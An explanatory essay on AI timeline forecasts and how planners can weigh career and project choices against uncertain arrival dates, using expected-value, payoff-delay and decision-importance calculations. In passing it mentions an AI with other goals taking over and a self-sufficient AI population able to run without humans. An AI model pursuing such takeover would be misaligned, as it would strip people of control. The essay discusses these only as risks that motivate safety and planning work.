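# Making Strategic Decisions When the Arrival Date of Advanced AI Is Uncertain

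## What a timeline forecast says and what a plan needs from it

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. That level is commonly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Nobody knows when either will arrive, but charities, funders, governments and people choosing careers have to commit money and years of work now, and the value of that work depends partly on the arrival date.

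Someone who runs a student group on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm, might have a year of free evenings to spend on one of two projects. She could help final-year students apply for jobs in the field this spring, or teach a course for first-years, most of whom will not look for work for another three years. If a well-informed friend told her that the median forecast for AGI is 2030, she would still find it hard to choose. The first-years will graduate at about that time, but she cannot tell from the median alone how likely AGI is to come before they do, how likely it is to come fifteen years after, or how much good either project would do in each case.

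### The shape of a forecast

A person's timelines are a probability distribution. The forecaster assigns a probability to every possible date and to "never", and these probabilities add up to one. Any single year is a summary of that distribution. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the interval starts and a 10% chance that it arrives after the interval ends, or never.

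For AI, these summaries differ widely. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher whom many regard as a leading voice for early arrival. He was forecasting when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the early 2026 version that Ord used, the distribution peaked in 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

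Statisticians call the long stretch of later dates right skew. It arises partly because the milestone cannot arrive before today but has no latest possible date. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, pointed out another reason in a reply to a reader. Growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows down the further ahead one projects, so the same uncertainty about how much more research AGI needs spans more calendar years. Ord makes a related point in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Early growth in computing power came partly from companies spending more and diverting existing chip capacity to AI, which they cannot do indefinitely. If very powerful AI has not appeared by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that it needs conceptual breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule.

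In a distribution of this shape, the mode comes before the median, and the two are easily confused. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of very fast progress, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Newspapers later reported that they had pushed back their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected, fairly, that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared an old mode with a new median. The forecasts had moved later, but part of the apparent delay came from switching statistics.

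Even when everybody uses the median correctly, it leaves out how the probability is spread over time. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, ending in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% across all later terms. A planner who hears "2030" and prepares for the 2029–2033 term has picked the most likely of the four periods and will still be wrong nearly two times in three. This breakdown is already more useful to the student organiser than the median. If her first-years graduate in 2029 or 2030, they have a slightly better than one-in-four chance of seeing AGI arrive before they graduate, and a better than one-in-three chance of working for about three years, possibly decades, before it arrives.

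A full forecast is hard to communicate. Ord thinks nearly everyone who hears "four years" will understand "between three and five years". He thinks a sharp policymaker who had the full curve explained to her would conclude that the forecaster has no idea, since arrival could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside even that range. He concedes that her summary leaves out some of the information in the curve, but thinks it is much better than the single number. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked what to tell friends who do not think in distributions. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another commenter proposed giving the median and the dates at 25% and 75%, much as American colleges report the test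 scores of the students they admit. Three numbers are clumsier in conversation but better for planning, because they show how far the later half of the forecast stretches.

### Why the range should be wide

People who argue about timelines tend to fall into a short camp, which expects AGI within a few years, or a long camp, which expects it to take ten years or more. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks that most people should hold a broad distribution over arrival dates instead of picking a side.

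One reason to keep a wide range of dates is that very capable people have studied the question and still disagree, drawing on evidence and rules of thumb from more fields than any one person can judge. To hold a narrow range, you must believe that your intellectual equals have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly than you do, though between equals that should happen about half the time.

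The experts are also individually much less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers more than twenty years. In 2023 he, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped considerably, and Ord says simply blending them would be a reasonable approach. Every leading estimate of transformative AI that Epoch AI summarised that year had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

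More recent figures support the second reason. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives three separate forecasts, one from each author, for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The three are colleagues at the AI Futures Project, share a model and see much the same evidence. Their dates for a 10% chance are within five months of one another, all in the first half of 2027, but their dates for a 90% chance span forty years, at 2030, 2050 and 2070. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, describes a more general version of this pattern, in which people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

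The argument from disagreement is the weaker of the two. A commenter in the forum discussion put about 25% on AI taking over all of AI research and development within two and a half years and 50% within five, and reported that deferring to other experts did little to change this. Deference widened the distribution and moved the median later, but it also raised the probability of very early arrival. That is compatible with a broad distribution, but it shows that deferring to peers is not in itself a reason to expect long timelines. The argument also assumes that the peers are about equally reliable. If one group has been wrong in the same direction for years, a sensible combined forecast should give that group less weight, and the forecast will then shift.

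### Where the forecasts stood in late 2026

The range of published views was, if anything, wider at the end of 2026 than when Ord wrote in March. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, is at the early end. All of the project's forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in its most aggressive model-based forecast in August, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4% chance.

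A standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) is at the late end of the range of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what the panel thought in April and May.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
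|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | Early 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
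| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown |

The rows are not directly comparable because their milestones differ, and differences of definition can have an enormous effect. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. But definitions are unlikely to explain most of the difference between the rows here. The AI Futures Project's milestone is AI better than the top human experts, while the panel's is AI better than the 90th percentile of professionals, so the group with the earlier date set the higher bar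 for skill. The panel's question does add a limit on cost, and it requires that the system be on sale and that most panellists agree it qualifies. Those conditions could add some years, but two decades would be surprising. The panel also answered half a year before METR published its estimate, which may explain some of the gap.

The panel's headline date of 2050 is the experts' median if AGI arrives this century, which they think is 80% likely. On the same condition, the institute also gives the experts' dates for a 25% chance (2039) and a 75% chance (2065). Multiplying these chances by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is rough, since it combines medians taken from many different people, but it puts the panel's overall even-odds date somewhere in the later 2050s. The AI Futures Project's figures assume no deliberate slowdown, so allowing for one lowers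 them too. For a planner who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a slowdown, 35–65% becomes roughly 28–52%, plus whatever chance remains of early arrival despite the slowdown.

### How far to trust each group

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI's arrival, but we can check shorter-range forecasts of AI progress. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed eighteen months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, both expecting much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. If you had expected what they predicted in six months to take six to eighteen, you would have done pretty well.

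Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, a survey of over a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have done it in September 2026. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more bullish than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. The *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had taken for hype, comes out as one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace.

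The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in an earlier tournament on existential risk had also underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly good. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and models scored 40.7%. The serious miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was twenty percentage points too low. So forecasters can do well on particular tests within a year, but their large errors were nearly always underestimates of progress.

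It seems right, then, to treat the panel's dates as probably too late and to give some weight to people whose forecasts sounded extreme in 2025, though how much weight is much less clear. Many of the misses share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and that he often placed his own forecasts halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. A dozen forecasts that went wrong for that reason are closer to one mistake than to twelve. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which matters a great deal for *transformative* AI. And a forecaster's record on benchmarks is an imperfect guide to their accuracy on AGI. The panel's superforecasters expected slower near-term progress than the experts did, yet their median date for AGI is slightly earlier.

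We should be similarly cautious about the rule for company leaders, which Todd offers for claims about the next six months. Stretching Amodei's 2025 statement by the same factor of one to three gives anything from 2026 to about 2034, which is again a broad distribution. The scoring is good evidence against assigning very little probability to the next few years, but it is almost no help in deciding how much to leave for the 2040s and beyond, because no forecast about those decades has come due.

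### From probabilities to a choice

Suppose the organiser has done all this and settled on a distribution she can defend. She still cannot choose between her two activities. What she needs is the expected value of each:

$$EV(a) = \sum_t P(t) \times V(a, t)$$

Here *a* is an action, *t* runs over the possible arrival dates (including "never"), *P(t)* is the probability of arrival at that date, and *V(a, t)* is how much good the action does if that date is the true one. The formula multiplies the probability of each date by the action's value for that date, then adds up the results. The forecast supplies only *P(t)*. The formula also assumes that the action does not change the arrival date. That is a safe assumption for a student group, but a government considering a slowdown could change the date, so it would need a separate probability distribution for each of its options.

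An example with invented values shows how much depends on the second factor. Helping final-year students into jobs is worth 10 units whenever AGI arrives. The first-year course is worth nothing if AGI arrives before January 2029, 12 units if it arrives in the following presidential term, and 20 if it arrives later, when the students have had time to reach senior positions.

| AGI arrives | Probability (Kokotajlo, early 2026) | Job applications | First-year course |
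|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 10 | 0 |
| 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 10 | 12 |
| 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 10 | 20 |
| Later or never | 24% | 10 | 20 |
| **Expected value** | | **10** | **11.6** |

The course is the better choice. Now suppose she doubts that extra years would make her students any more useful, and lowers both 20s to 12. The course's value falls to 8.6 and the job applications become the better choice, although no probability has changed. If she had planned only for the median, 2030, she would have taught the course in both cases, because in that year it is worth 12 against 10 on either set of values. On the second set, that would have been a mistake.

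Two people can therefore accept the same forecast and rightly do different things. According to Sarma and colleagues, a decision also depends on the decision-maker's values, the available options, the constraints of money and politics, and how much risk is tolerable. Even if the organiser's friend replaced "2030" with a very carefully built probability distribution, the organiser would still have to work out how long each activity takes to produce results and how much difference her students could make if AGI came early or late.

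## Which milestone matters, and how long the work takes to pay off

Whether the organiser's work comes too late depends on which kind of AI would make it useless. An AI that can write all of a company's software might arrive years before one that changes how governments run, so someone training as a programmer should worry about a different date from someone training as a civil servant. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra recommends forecasting different milestones for different purposes.

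### What each milestone would disrupt

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development, has some of the most exact definitions of the first three milestones below.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Plans it would probably disrupt first |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | All the programming at a company building AGI | Retraining as a programmer; spending years on a software tool |
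| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, including choosing experiments as well as the best human researchers do | A doctorate in machine learning; a technical field that relies on human researchers |
| AI that beats top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as the best humans | Careers in analysis, writing or management |
| Transformative AI | Change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or leaving half of people permanently unemployable | Nearly everything, including movements and institutions |

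A policy fellowship, a book and a research field may therefore have different deadlines. The fellowship places someone in a government office, where she is useful for as long as officials make decisions about AI and listen to people they know, and an automated coder would hardly affect that. A book is useful while its readers can still act on what they read, and they may lose that ability before or after AI can write a better book. A technical research field could reach its deadline earlier than either, because a superhuman AI researcher would replace the people in it, though their published results might still be useful to the AIs that took over the research.

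For work that aims to influence human decisions, the best deadline may be the point of no return, after which those decisions can no longer change how things turn out. The table does not include it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the date when an AI gains some capability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the point of no return. The point of no return is harder to forecast than a capability because it also depends on what people allow AI to do. Cotra tries to get closer to it with a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population: AIs, chips, robots and factories that could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. An AI that could run the whole system would not count if nobody had put it in charge.

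The choice of milestone matters most when the milestones are far apart. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would follow within three years of an automated coder. That left a 40% chance of a longer gap, during which a policy fellow might still have plenty of work after programmers had lost their jobs. In the November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, the early milestones are close together, and a superhuman AI researcher and AI able to do all white-collar work could both arrive in 2027.

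Even then, the gap between beating experts and transforming the world could be long. The AI Futures Project counts an AI as beating top experts if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. An AI could pass that test while people were still doing nearly all of those jobs. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He guesses that acquiring them could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job.

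### If there is no single before and after

Some people reject the search for the right milestone altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform the world, but only gradually. In a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

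Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. After a company builds a better model, other people have to turn it into useful products, and then organisations have to train their staff and change how they work while laws and social norms catch up. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Whether a new AI system will transform anything is therefore still undecided when it is released, and we could say only in retrospect that it was AGI. They apply similar reasoning to catastrophic risk, distinguishing the tasks an AI can do from its power to change the world, which depends on what people let it do. They think people can keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes.

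If they are right, the organiser has no deadline, because conditions will change gradually, and faster in some sectors than in others. She could ignore a company's announcement that it had built AGI, and should watch whether the employers her students hope to join are changing whom they hire. A project that takes five years would lose little by being slow. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to test AI carefully on their own processes before adopting it, and governments to concentrate on helping AI spread productively and safely. They see little value in export controls that extend the United States' lead over China by a few months, since that hardly matters if the effects take decades. For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the general approach, with reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right.

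The evidence since 2025 supports part of this view. AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected but has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit, because of bottlenecks such as computing power and data collection. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate makes it harder to rely on those bottlenecks, although a doubling is far from a limitless speed-up. Narayanan and Kapoor said they could be wrong, that AI improving itself might have some sudden effects, and that society should have early warning systems for it. So even on their account, AI self-improvement is worth watching for, and the superhuman AI researcher is a better marker of it than AGI is.

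The disagreement is largely about where AI has to spread before it matters. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the AI was capable enough, because AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. Hospitals and law firms could take decades to adopt a technology that AI companies and chip designers adopt at once. I would not base a plan for influencing those companies on slow diffusion, but someone planning a career in hospital administration reasonably could.

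### The discount for arriving late

Suppose that a milestone does work as a deadline for some project. The planner then needs the project's payoff delay, which is the time between starting the work and its having most of its effect. The simplest assumption is that the project does an amount of good *V* if it pays off before the milestone and none if it pays off afterwards. In the expected-value formula, *V(a, t)* is then zero for every arrival date before the payoff and *V* for every later date, so the sum shrinks to

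$$EV = V \times P(T > d)$$

where *d* is the payoff delay, *T* is the time until the milestone arrives, and *P(T > d)* is the probability that it has not arrived when the work pays off.

Ord applies this to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, win a contract, write it, get it published, and then wait a year or more for it to have enough influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He might therefore regret writing the book, but its expected value is still 80% of what it would be if he ignored AI timelines. After his earlier book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, Ord thought there was no time for another. He now thinks he overrated that argument.

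With a 50% chance of arrival within five years, the same book keeps half its value. According to Levin (2026), on the blog Multiplier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sees a roughly 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by March 2031. A book begun in late 2026 would have its effect a few months after that, so it would keep slightly less than half its value if automated research were what made it useless. But that is probably the wrong milestone for a book aimed at voters or ministers, and the discount should be smaller.

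### How much better a slow project has to be

A slow project beats a fast one when its discounted value is higher:

$$V_{slow} \times P(T > d_{slow}) > V_{fast} \times P(T > d_{fast})$$

Dividing both sides gives the multiple that the slow project needs:

$$\frac{V_{slow}}{V_{fast}} > \frac{P(T > d_{fast})}{P(T > d_{slow})}$$

If the fast project pays off almost at once, the numerator of the right-hand fraction is close to one, so the required multiple is about one divided by the share of value that the slow project keeps.

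| Chance that the milestone arrives before the slow project pays off | Value the slow project keeps | How many times better it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 65% | 35% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

The required multiple rises slowly at first and then very steeply as the chance of early arrival increases. Two people who put that chance at 20% and 50% disagree a lot about AI, but both will choose a slow project that is more than twice as good as the alternative. Moving from 80% to 90% is a smaller change of opinion, but it doubles the multiple. The required multiple is lower when both projects are fairly slow. Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years and a 20% chance within five, so on his forecast a five-year project needs to be only 1.125 times as good as a three-year one.

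In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's value matters little if the project would otherwise have ten or a hundred times the impact. The arithmetic is correct, but multiples that large are hard to recognise in advance. One of his examples is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give more to charity, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. Another is AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose both after they had succeeded, but a planner has to average in the projects that fail. If a new organisation would do twenty times as much good as the alternative but has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, it is twice as good in expectation, and a 50% chance of early arrival is enough to cancel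 that advantage.

Using a single payoff date can also overstate the value of a project whose benefits build up over many years. Suppose half of a book's effect comes after five years and the other half after twelve. On Ord's forecast, which has a median of about twelve years for transformative AI, the early half keeps 80% of its value and the later half keeps 50%. The book as a whole keeps 65%, rather than the 80% implied by a single five-year date.

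### When late work still has value

All these figures assume that late work is worthless, which is often too harsh. Ord himself says only that plans reaching fruition after transformative AI are likely to be "significantly disrupted". Levin objects to treating the milestone as a deadline at all, because important decisions about AI will fall both before and after it, and some have probably been made already. The formula can allow for this with one more number, *k*, the fraction of its value that the work has if the milestone arrives first:

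$$EV = V \times [P(T > d) + k \times P(T \le d)]$$

| If the milestone arrives first, the work is worth | Value with a 20% chance of early arrival | Value with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*k* = 0) | 80% | 50% |
| Half as much (*k* = 0.5) | 90% | 75% |
| Twice as much (*k* = 2) | 120% | 150% |

Some technical safety research belongs in the top row. A method for making AI share human goals is useless if researchers finish it after an AI with other goals has taken over, which is why Ord calls transformative AI "the deadline for alignment".

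A policy fellowship is more likely to keep part of its value. If governments are still making decisions after AI overtakes human experts, an official with good contacts and a sound understanding of AI could influence them, although she would have missed the earlier decisions and might have much more competition from AI advisers. If late work keeps half its value (*k* = 0.5), a slow project facing a 50% chance of early arrival has to be only 1.33 times as good as an immediate one, compared with twice as good if late work were worthless.

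Other work could matter more once the milestone has passed. Ord's examples of worthwhile slow projects include institutions for a world with little work left for humans. Levin expects that, if humanity avoids the worst risks, some of its most important decisions will be about how to use AI to improve civilisation. An early arrival can raise the value of projects like these.

A planner can easily set *k* too high, however. *k* should measure what the human work would add in a world where AI could do much of it too. A book about how to share the wealth that AI creates might have a more urgent subject after the milestone, but if an AI could write a better one in an afternoon, the author's five years of work would have added very little. Legal authority and trust between people are probably harder for AI to supply quickly, so a high *k* is easier to justify for work that builds them. The planner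 also has to be able to finish the work, which may be difficult if her funders or colleagues have moved on to an emergency.

### How many slow projects survive

Ord gives a list of activities that can pay off handsomely but only after some years:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement or community
- writing a book
- doing foundational research or completing a PhD
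- making a major career change
- climbing the ladder in government or another large organisation
- training promising students in AI safety or governance

He thinks quicker options would beat most of these over the next three years alone. But he guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best about half the time after she considers them. His reason is that a person's best option is often several times better than her second best. He concludes that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that take five years or more.

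The guess looks cautious if the only drawback of slow work is that it may finish too late. On Ord's own forecast, a project that takes five to ten years has to be between 1.25 and just under 2 times as good as an immediate alternative, so an option that is several times better would easily qualify. Someone who gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years would need a multiple of at least 2, and should expect fewer slow projects to qualify. But Ord's guess also reflects his expectation that AI safety and governance will attract more people and attention over time, so direct work on them may do more good now than in five years. He thinks this is sometimes a bigger reason to favour fast work than the risk of finishing too late.

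## Weighting futures by how much the work can change

Ord expects direct work on AI safety to do less good as more people join the field. If he is right, the timing of the work matters even for someone certain to finish before AGI arrives. A year of work in 2027 might be worth more than a year in 2033, whether AGI arrives in 2034 or 2044. A deadline calculation leaves out this difference because it counts every year before AGI equally.

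In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Levin asks when people will make the decisions that matter most and how much a particular person could improve them, rather than when AI will reach some level of capability.

### Decision importance and leverage

Decision importance is the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in a given period. The shares add up to 100%, as the probabilities in a forecast do, but they cover decisions made both before and after a milestone.

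Someone can therefore place most decision importance after their median date for advanced AI. In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt put roughly 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. He thinks fully automated AI research is as likely as not by early 2031, but he places 60% of decision importance in 2033 or later.

Leverage, written *V(a, t)* in the expected-value formula, is how much good an action *a* that uses a fixed amount of time or money does if the milestone arrives at time *t*. It depends on the kind of work as well as the date. Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* that policy work inside an AI company can matter even on very short timelines, and work on US government policy matters on nearly all of them, while work on Chinese domestic policy matters more if there are many years left. In Forethought's *Short Timelines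 Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill write that supporting a candidate for state office is worth more on long timelines, because the candidate has time to rise to a more powerful post. A detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques is worth most if AGI comes soon.

### A master's degree, weighed three ways

Levin tests his method on someone who could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. He assumes the degree would make her 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. He treats both routes as equally good from 2037 on, because employers would then care more about the rest of her career than about the degree. He also assumes that nothing else changes her effectiveness.

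If she plans for transformative AI to arrive at the end of 2033, she gets seven years of work without the degree. With it, she gets five years at 1.4 times the effect, equivalent to seven years without it. When Levin replaces the single date with a probability distribution, the degree is only slightly better.

The degree has a clearer advantage under Greenblatt's decision importance. Starting work at once lets her influence all the periods up to 2036, which hold 15 + 25 + 20 = 60% of the importance. With the degree, she misses the first period but the other two are multiplied by 1.4, giving 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

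Finally, Levin multiplies each period's importance by a leverage weight. The weight is 3 for worlds where AI arrives before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036, and one-third for anything later. He then rescales the products to add up to 100% again and calls the result a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage weight | Product | Rescaled share |
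|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

Now the degree loses heavily.

| How she weighs the years to 2036 | Start work in 2027 | Take the degree first |
|---|---|---|
| One date, end of 2033 | 7 | 7 |
| Decision importance | 60 | 63 |
| Decision importance and leverage | 87 | 61 |

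Levin concludes that it is better to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose". He accepts that a master's degree may still be right for some people, though he probably won't return to his own after four years of leave. He is also unsure whether the AI safety field as a whole puts too little effort into scenarios where advanced AI arrives early.

### How fragile the answer is

The result depends mostly on the weight of 3. Call the leverage before 2029 *w*, with leverage in 2029–2036 set at 1. Two years at university cost her 15 × *w*. In return, she gains 40% on the 45 points of importance in the next two periods, which is 18. She breaks even when

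$$15w = 0.4 \times 45 = 18, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 1.2$$

She should take the job if she has more than 1.2 times as much leverage before 2029 as afterwards. The one-third weight on the years after 2036 doesn't affect this choice, because both routes are equally good by then.

Levin says that his weights are "quite possibly" totally wrong. He adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and he thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. His advice would stay the same if the true weight were 2 or 1.5, but it would reverse if the weight were 1, meaning no extra leverage. The student therefore only needs to judge whether her own early leverage is noticeably higher than her later leverage, which is not trivial but is much easier than working out whether 3 is right.

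She also needs to trust the 15%. If Greenblatt moved three points of importance from after 2036 to before 2029, raising the 15% to 18%, the two routes would tie even with equal leverage. His forecasts have moved by far more than that. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he nearly doubled his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a bit below 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". His decision-importance shares also predate the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Someone who accepts those forecasts probably has enough reason to take the job without any argument about leverage.

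Levin also assumes that a beginner is as useful in her first week as in her fifth year, but this simplification matters less than one might expect. Suppose instead that she is only half as effective for her first two years in any job. This makes starting in 2027 less valuable, but the graduate would also be a beginner if she started in 2029. If importance is evenly spread within 2029–2032, the break-even weight rises only from 1.20 to 1.23.

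A more serious problem is that Levin multiplies the importance of decisions in a calendar period by a leverage weight for an arrival date, and the two don't quite match. Some decisions made before 2029, possibly including a law that Congress passes in 2028, will matter even if AGI arrives in 2040. But other people would then have twelve years to amend that law, so there is little reason to give her influence on it a weight of 3. If only half of the early importance belongs to worlds where AI arrives early, the average weight falls from 3 to 2. That is still well above 1.2, so Levin's conclusion still holds after this correction if his weight of 3 is roughly right.

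The degree is also a fairly flexible way to prepare for long timelines. If advanced AI does not arrive before 2029, the graduate still has a useful qualification. Levin points out that research designed for a late arrival is riskier, because the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like many years from now.

### Fewer people working on the problem

Levin, drawing on Greenblatt, gives two reasons to expect more leverage on short timelines. One is neglectedness, since each extra person can contribute more when few people are working on a problem. If AGI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably start paying attention, and existing projects will have had time to solve part of the problem.

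Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a simple model. If we are so unsure how hard a problem is that its difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, doubling the total effort adds about the same chance of success whether the field grows from 10 researchers to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher is then worth a hundred times more in the small field than in the large one. The value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work the problem will receive before the deadline.

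Cotton-Barratt compared *S*, the problem of making AI safe if human-level AI came "soon" (within 20 years of 2015), with *L*, the same problem if it came 20 to 70 years later:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here *v* is the value of a little extra work, *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant present-day work would be to it, and *r* is the total work the problem will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. By their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and the later problem would receive ten times as much total work. On these figures, extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival (0.22 × 1.5 ×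 10 = 3.3).

That model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's alternative model assumes the opposite extreme, in which each field grows exponentially and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost decades later. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was three times as much for the later problem, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work on late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

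Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and leaned weakly towards doing more for early arrival. Five researchers answered the question about total future work, and their ratios ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians held fixed, that range moves the first result from 0.46 to 9.9, so it can favour either side. The numbers do not carry over directly to 2026, when arrival in 2034 no longer counts as especially soon. But the comparison shows that the neglectedness argument depends on whether someone's work recruits others. If it does, they have less reason to prioritise early arrival.

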